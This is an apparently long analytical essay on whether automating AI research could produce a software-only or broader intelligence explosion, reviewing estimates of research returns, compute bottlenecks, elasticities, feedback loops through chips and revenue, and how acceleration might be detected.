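Nobody can measure R for AI researchers that don't exist yet, so Eth and Davidson use estimates from past human research. R is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research in a field doubles. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Returns above 1 wouldn't be unusual for computing, since Davidson's earlier estimates for hardware are about 5 to 7.

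Eth and Davidson then adjust the software figures by judgement. They raise them for improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and again for new capabilities, which efficiency figures miss. Each of these adjustments might double R, and together they give a range of 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more chips. The adjustments are about as large as the estimates, and the final range includes values on both sides of the threshold.

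Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated R again in a November 2025 essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection. They measured research by the number of published papers and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if R stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation.

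Papers are a rough measure of research because ideas cross from one field to another. Language models, for example, link their layers in a way that came largely from work on image recognition. The estimates also have wide margins of error that include values below 1.

### How much can extra researchers do without extra chips?

Chips are the most obvious possible limit, because AIs doing research would need the same chips to run themselves and their experiments. Even recent models of AI progress often leave this out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, leaves the role of experiments, and how chips are divided between experiments and other uses, to later work.

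In the two-input function, let Y be the speed of software progress, K the compute for experiments and L research labour. With an elasticity below 1, unlimited labour can raise Y only to a^(1/r) × K. Researchers at Epoch AI took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing by the economists Oberfield and Raval. This gives

r = 1 − 1/0.7 = −3/7

With equal weights (a = 1/2) and K = 1, the maximum speed is

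Y = (1/2)^(−7/3) = 2^(7/3) ≈ 5

Even an unlimited number of researchers could therefore make progress only about five times as fast. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) rounds r to −0.4 and gets a factor of 6. The next table shows how much the result depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Maximum speed |
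|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | none |

The Epoch AI researchers concluded that, at an elasticity of 0.7, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. The fivefold ceiling limits the speed of progress rather than the total, so it doesn't establish that conclusion by itself. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months today, R is 1.4, and unlimited researchers immediately make progress five times as fast. The next doubling takes 36 days. Research can't speed up further, so each later doubling takes 1.64 times as long as the one before. Efficiency still rises 16-fold in the first year, compared with fourfold at today's pace, but the fifth doubling takes almost nine months.

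### Is manufacturing a good guide?

Davidson thinks the elasticity in AI research is higher than in manufacturing. Studies of factories typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it many thousandfold. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. In a small survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company, instead of average. Their median guess was six times as fast, which is above the fivefold ceiling for unlimited labour.

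Factories also need years to reorganise when one input becomes abundant, but AI researchers might redesign their work in days or weeks. They could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop experiments once the result is clear, or work on improvements that need little computing, such as better prompts. Above all, they could run smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute.

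Small experiments can also mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good on small models but not on large ones. Small experiments may also miss methods that help only larger models. For example, training a model to reason at length before answering would probably not have helped GPT-2.

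Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that its exact value within this range makes little difference in the early stages of an explosion. But judging by the table, the value matters fairly early. A thousandfold rise in labour speeds up research 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at 1.

A low elasticity is also hard to reconcile with the past. The formula treats both inputs alike, so if unlimited researchers can speed up progress at most fivefold, the same limit applies to unlimited chips. Between 2012 and 2025, compute for AI experiments grew by a factor of roughly 100 million, and research labour by perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If the two were in balance in 2012 and the elasticity was 0.7, compute would now be so plentiful that 10% more of it would speed up research by less than 0.2%. Companies would then have little reason to buy more, yet OpenAI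 spent more on research compute than on salaries in 2024.

A defender of the low ceiling can answer that researchers lack experiments close in size to the largest models, not computing in general. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments has fallen. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress should then have slowed over the past ten years, and it didn't. This is good evidence against a limit so strict that extra researchers couldn't have made up for the missing experiments. A milder limit would be harder to see, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time.

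### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI research itself. They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and computing, which implies

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

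Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58 for raw compute, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for doubts about the data. In the second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which they measure by dividing research compute by the compute the company uses to train its models. The estimate is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the same allowance. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, so they treat the result as zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

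Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The second version therefore in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, although it is meant to measure how companies respond when such experiments become more expensive. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, some wages come from job advertisements, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork.

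Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only wage differences that follow local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

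They describe the results as similar in every case, but a different way of calculating compute prices moves the raw-compute estimate below 1. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 still gives a maximum speed of about 325 times today's, so an explosion could go a long way before reaching it. The gap between the two columns matters much more than this change.

Adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right input. This counts against the raw-compute version. Both versions could still be wrong, because companies were scaling up rapidly throughout these years and may have changed their mix of people and chips for reasons unrelated to prices.

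In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, software can explode only if percentage gains in efficiency get easier to find as software improves. If that were true, human researchers could set off an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### If better software makes experiments cheaper

Even an elasticity of exactly 1, which has no ceiling, may not be enough for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate of R from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. In continuously compounded yearly rates, software efficiency grew by 1.1 (about threefold a year), compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute in 2024 and $700 million on salaries. After some adjustments, Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds, so

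R = 1.1 / (2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85) ≈ 1

With a fixed stock of chips, only labour can grow. Labour has a weight of one third, so the effective returns are a third of R, or about 0.3. Dividing the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 by three gives 0.4 to 0.6. On these figures, progress would slow even after AI had taken over all the research.

This calculation assumes that better software multiplies the researchers but not the experiments. A constant-compute model drops that assumption and lets accumulated ideas make both inputs more productive, even though the chips stay the same. One version is

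growth rate of A = c × A^(−1/R) × (A^g × K)^(2/3) × (A × L)^(1/3)

A is software efficiency, K is the compute for experiments, L is the compute that runs AI researchers, and c is a constant. The factor A^(−1/R) makes ideas harder to find as software improves. The exponent g measures how much better software increases the number of useful experiments that the same chips can run. With K and L fixed, growth accelerates if

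(2/3)g + 1/3 > 1/R

| g | Experiments | R needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cost as much compute as before | Above 3 |
| 0.5 | Get cheaper, but more slowly than AI researchers do | Above 1.5 |
| 1 | Get cheaper as fast as AI researchers do | Above 1 |

Ho and Whitfill's range for R, 1.2 to 1.9, is below the threshold for acceleration if g is 0, above it if g is 1, and on both sides of it if g is 0.5. Acceleration is also possible in this model with an elasticity below 1. The slower-growing input then determines the pace, and for g up to 1 the condition becomes g > 1/R. With R = 1.9, g would have to be above about 0.53.

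Much of the disagreement is therefore about g. It is close to 0 if researchers have to test ideas at nearly the size of the largest models and companies use every efficiency gain to make those models more powerful. A company could instead stop scaling up its largest model for a while and use the gains to run more experiments. Chan and colleagues similarly say the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do.

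Time could also limit progress. In the simplest models, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but in practice researchers often have to wait for one experiment to finish before starting the next. A large training run can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson think efficiency gains could shorten the runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a 10-fold gain for making the model better. They expect long training runs to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

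### Did past gains depend on more chips?

If software progress needs growing compute, the history of AI should show it. The first difficulty in checking this is that nobody knows how fast software has improved. Epoch AI compares estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency by Ho and colleagues (2024 and 2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and Scher (2025). Ho's own best guess includes gains made after a model's main training.

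| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide partly because few developers reveal how much compute they use. One method compares models of equal ability to see how much less compute the later one needed. This can be badly wrong over short periods. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 240-million-fold. Other methods use statistical models that assume every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false.

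If software improved tenfold a year, Ho and Whitfill's estimate from the OpenAI data would roughly double, to about 2. A third of that is still below the threshold of 1. Unless experiments come to need less compute, software would have to improve about 30-fold a year for the effective returns to reach 1. That rate is within Ho's range but well above his best guess.

The estimates may also count the effects of more compute as software progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with older and newer methods. An older design called the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to reach a modest level of accuracy. It needed 29 times as much to reach a higher level, and about 77 times as much at the scale of the largest models of 2017.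 Several other improvements, including a better method for adjusting a model during training, gave about the same benefit at every scale.

Extending these trends to the much larger models of recent years gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of it comes from two changes that help more at larger scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

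Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new invention. On Epoch AI's reading of the experiments, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, so the advantage grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If that pattern continued while training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, their average pace since 2010, the transformer alone would raise measured efficiency almost 1.9-fold a year. That growth would stop if training runs stayed the same size. Estimates of R that credit all growth in measured efficiency to researchers are therefore too high.

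But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the 20,000-fold figure applies to models trained with about 10^23. The pattern may not hold over a gap that large. The study also didn't test better training data, which may account for much of the progress. Ho points out that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

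Some gains from better data depend on compute too. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would still have to train the larger model first.

Ho now thinks a software-only explosion is less likely than he used to, but still possible. He gives about a 15% chance that automated AI research would bring a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. Davidson gave 10% to 40% for a gain of that size without more hardware. Their estimates overlap, although they disagree about how much compute limits research. Both estimates are personal judgements rather than results from a model.

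### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to groups of researchers and measuring how much each group improves an algorithm. The budgets would have to differ enormously. The table shows research output as a share of output with the full budget, calculated using the two-input function with equal weights.

| Compute budget | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
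|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| A tenth | 24% | 32% | 46% |
| A hundredth | 4% | 10% | 35% |

Halving the budget gives nearly the same result at all three elasticities, and differences in talent and luck would easily outweigh the small differences between them. The budget would have to be cut to about a hundredth for the results to differ clearly. The elasticities are also hard to tell apart in historical data, because compute and staff mostly grew together.

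Another experiment would test how many of the improvements that researchers found on small models still work on much larger ones. The results would give a better idea of g, and of how far laboratories can get with small experiments. Testing an idea at the scale of a leading model takes as much compute as training one, so few organisations outside the leading AI companies could afford the experiment.

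In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, still called the evidence on compute mixed. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

Automation is becoming a test of whether better software can make up for a fixed stock of chips. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, so labour in the formula has grown by much less than these figures suggest. But as AI takes over more of the work, research labour should start to grow much faster than compute. If software progress then hardly speeds up, a low ceiling becomes much more likely.

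## What happens when software, hardware and output feed one another?

A software-only explosion has to happen on a fixed stock of chips. But AI that speeds up research could also help engineers design better chips, and companies that earn more with AI can buy more chips. The extra compute would support more research on both software and chips. This feedback loop might keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone can't.

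Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive the condition for explosive growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* By this they mean growth faster than exponential, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

### One condition for several loops

Their model treats software, chip quality and general research as separate research sectors. General research stands for the other science and technology that makes the economy more productive. A further sector makes ordinary output, and people buy chips out of that output, like other capital. AI does a share f of the tasks in each sector, and people do the rest. The amount of work AI can do is

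AI labour = software × chip quality × number of chips

Ideas get harder to find at a rate b, which differs between sectors. If a sector's technology doubles, it takes 2^b times as much research effort to keep the technology growing at the same rate.

| Sector | b | Effort needed after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Chip quality | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| Software | 1 | Twice as much |
| General research | 3.1 | 8.6 times as much |

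Growth is explosive if

fY + fS/bS + fH/bH + fA/[(1−a)bA] > 1

Y stands for output, S for software, H for chip quality and A for general research, and 1−a is labour's share of income.

To see where the chip term comes from, suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in chip research and AI labour rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 1 between tasks, research effort rises by 58% (a factor of 10^0.2). Because b is 0.2, this is just enough to keep chip quality growing at its old rate until it has risen tenfold. Chips ten times as good then raise AI labour tenfold again, so the loop sustains itself.

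The other terms follow in the same way. Let gX be the growth rate of AI labour. In steady growth, software grows at (fS/bS) × gX and chip quality at (fH/bH) × gX. Output, and with it the number of chips, grows at fY × gX because AI helps with production, plus fA × gX/[(1−a)bA] because general technology improves. These growth rates must add up to gX, so the four terms multiplying gX must add up to 1. If they add up to more, no steady rate is possible and growth keeps speeding up.

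The next table works out the terms with labour's share at two thirds.

| Tasks that AI does | Output | Software | Chip quality | General research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of chip research | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13.4% of every sector | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| All software research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All general research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.32 |

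Growth would become explosive once AI did more than 20% of chip research, or more than 13% of the work in every sector. Automating all of production and nothing else would give a value of exactly 1, which means steady exponential growth, like that of self-reproducing factories.

Davidson and colleagues simulate the case in the last row, with other values chosen to fit trends in AI progress. Within six years, the simulated economy reaches a singularity, a date at which its growth becomes infinite. In practice, something outside the model would stop the acceleration before then.

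The software term, which is the same as the returns to research R, is uncertain. Eth and Davidson put it between 0.5 and 2. At 0.5, the sum in the last row falls to 0.82 and growth isn't explosive. Raising automation in the other sectors from 5% to 8% would bring the sum back to 1. Modest feedback from chips and output could therefore sustain growth that software feedback alone could not, which makes the software-only debate less decisive than it looks.

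### If tasks are complements

The table assumes an elasticity of 1. If it is lower, the outcome depends on the percentage by which research effort rises when AI labour rises by 1%. That percentage starts at f but falls as AI labour becomes plentiful. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

The task model gives an idea of how fast is enough. In the next table, the elasticity is one half, AI starts with half of the tasks in chip research, and human labour stays constant.

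| AI labour | Effect of 1% more AI labour if AI still does half of the tasks | Share of tasks AI must do to keep the effect at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 91% |

If automation stops at half of the tasks, chip research falls back to the 20% line once AI labour has quadrupled. To avoid this, AI has to keep taking over tasks, including those hardest to automate. Some of these are physical, such as running trial wafers through new equipment, so automating them may require new machines.

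### A better chip still needs a factory

The chip term is large because b is so low for chips, at 0.2. That value reflects how much engineers have improved designs and manufacturing processes as research effort has grown. It doesn't measure how quickly companies can build plants that use them. In the past, research and construction sped up or slowed down together. If AI made chip research ten times as fast, new processes might arrive long before there were plants to use them, and the historical figure would be a poor guide.

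The condition does not include construction time. Output spent on chips adds to the stock immediately, whereas GATE at least makes fast expansion more expensive. The model behind the condition also assumes that a better design improves every chip, including those already installed. This second simplification doesn't change the condition, because in steady growth new chips eventually replace the old ones and the stock catches up. But it does change the timing, so it affects the six-year claim.

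In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time one round of a feedback loop takes its generation time. He shows that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems design the computers they run on, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if a new generation of computers always takes at least a year to design, make and install, speed has risen only eightfold by then.

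Growth can still be faster than exponential when each generation takes a fixed time, because each round can raise capability by a larger percentage than the last. Suppose capability starts at 1 and its percentage growth rate is proportional to its level, starting at 100% a year. Without any delay, capability would become infinite after exactly one year. The next table shows what happens if the growth rate instead updates only once per round.

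| Time for one round | Time until capability has grown at least 500-fold |
|---|---|
| No delay | 1 year |
| 1 month | 1 year and 5 months |
| 1 year | 4 years |
| 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 years | 9 years |

Longer rounds delay the explosion by years but don't make it gradual. With one-year rounds, capability rises from 42 times its original level to about 1,800 times in the fourth year.

Real loops vary in length. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives seconds for improving the program that organises a model's work, months for developing better training methods, and decades for developing a successor to EUV lithography. The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same.

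This is a serious problem for the six-year result. In that scenario, software contributes exactly 1 to the sum, so on fixed hardware it improves at a constant rate. The excess over 1 comes from chips, production and general research, with chips supplying three quarters of it. TSMC's chief executive says moving to a new manufacturing process takes five years. At that pace, six years would allow about one such move, though probably several rounds of new chip designs on existing processes. AI could shorten these times, but an explosion to infinity would require them to shrink towards zero.

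Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for a software loop with a fixed delay. Without the delay, taking Chan and colleagues' central estimate that R is 1.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, their basic model reaches infinity in about 17 months. Any fixed delay prevents this, but growth stays faster than exponential. In the long run,

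ln(ln A) ≈ t × ln(R) / D

where A is software efficiency, t is time and D is the delay. With R = 1.39 and a delay of one month, the total number of doublings itself doubles about every two months. With a delay of two years, it takes more than four years.

Davidson and colleagues may therefore have the right condition for growth to accelerate but the wrong timing in their simulation. Whether or when growth accelerates matters less for safety than for the mathematics. Ord points out that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. He thinks growth could plausibly climb from an exponential rate set by human researchers to a much faster one set by machines, and eventually level off.

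### Is the fastest loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI's contribution to AI research already sustains an acceleration. They start with what they call the core loop. More capable AI adds to research effort, research makes algorithms more efficient, and efficient algorithms make AI more capable. The strength of the loop is a product of elasticities, so one weak link can break it. The condition is

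return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale. The index's rise with compute suggests that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The return to research is again R, which they set to 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year.

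The missing number is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. It has to be at least

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15%

At that level, a one-point gain raises research effort by about 15%. This eventually raises efficiency by about as much, which adds another point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

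For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

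The threshold is less certain than this comparison suggests, because it depends on two growth rates that nobody outside the companies knows well. Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. Research inputs may also be growing faster now that companies run so many AI agents. The table assumes sevenfold growth for illustration.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research inputs | Gain per point needed |
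|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 7-fold | 27% |
| 10-fold | 7-fold | 13% |

In the second row, the estimate of 9% is above the threshold and the conclusion reverses.

There is also a doubt about the last link in the loop. The figure of 0.065 comes from models trained with more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. But the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms help much more at larger scale. In the most extreme version, capability is

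C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, further improvements in algorithms add nothing until a company gets more chips. Reality is probably less extreme. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their runs kept growing, and they might find others if compute stopped growing.

### What the developers have measured

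The estimate of 9% is based on what researchers at one company said about themselves. Cunningham and colleagues also collect other figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026, and Li and colleagues report a later figure from OpenAI.

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain | About 4-fold |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Up about 8-fold |
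| Anthropic | How often Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people | 64%, against 50% for Claude models from 2025 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute that runs AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months |
| OpenAI | Running time of AI agents in mid-August | 3.1 workdays per human workday |

Going by these figures, AI seems to be doing much more of the work, but none of them measures how much faster research goes. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's 100-fold rise must have started from a share of 1% or less, since a share can't exceed 100%. The running time of agents shows how much work the company gives them, but it doesn't show how much of that work is useful. OpenAI notes that its researchers also had more compute during this period, and that people still have to direct the agents.

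The self-reported gains vary widely too. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, put theirs at 1.4-fold to 2-fold. Spread over 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also refers only to human work, which is one of several inputs to research. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by about 59%, or 3% per point.

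An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Early coding assistants contributed little, so most of the gain probably came with the later models. If the last eight points brought all of a fourfold gain, each point brought a gain of 19%, which is above the 15% threshold. A company therefore can't use a single average to judge whether its next model will exceed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, who agree that the effect per point is probably increasing, suggest a randomised trial in which some researchers get a more capable model and others don't.

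### When better models pay for more chips

The comparison of 9% with 15% leaves out the extra revenue that a more capable model earns its developer, which can pay for more chips to train models, run experiments and operate AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues include these loops in a fuller version of their condition, which they don't estimate. They expect the loops that run through the economy to be slower.

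Their other figures allow a rough estimate. At 9% per ECI point, the core loop supplies about 0.59 of the 1 needed. If we give compute a weight of two thirds in research and ignore any gains from extra data, each point would have to raise a company's compute budget by about 4% for the loops through revenue to supply the remaining 0.41. Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, and the 16-point gain took more than a year, so revenue grew by at least 7% per point.

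On these figures, the whole system may already be past the threshold, even though the core loop isn't. But better models caused only part of the revenue growth, since many customers were still finding uses for older ones. Companies have also funded most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue. And the condition assumes that compute grows in step with spending, but in a shortage much of the extra money goes into higher prices.

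Even with enough money, new chip plants and data centres take time to build, which delays this loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. For several years, self-sustaining acceleration through revenue could therefore look much like the growth of any industry that expands quickly by reinvesting its earnings.

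### How soon would anyone notice?

An acceleration might be well under way before anyone could detect it in the data. Li and colleagues model progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random, and ask how many an observer needs to see to tell acceleration from steady growth. With estimates from Chan and colleagues and a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 29 improvements if each raises efficiency by 10%. By then efficiency has risen 16-fold, and on average two thirds of the time to the model's singularity has passed. If each improvement raises efficiency by only 1%, the observer needs to see about 129, but by then efficiency has risen less than fourfold. A real observer would need longer, because the model's observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the initial rate exactly.

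A temporary spurt could also look like the start of a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary algorithms whose compute requirements add up. If both require the same amount and AI cuts one requirement to almost nothing, total efficiency nearly doubles, then stalls until the other algorithm improves. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

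*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence of a coming explosion, because an explosion depends on what happens at capability levels nobody has reached yet. The paper suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.
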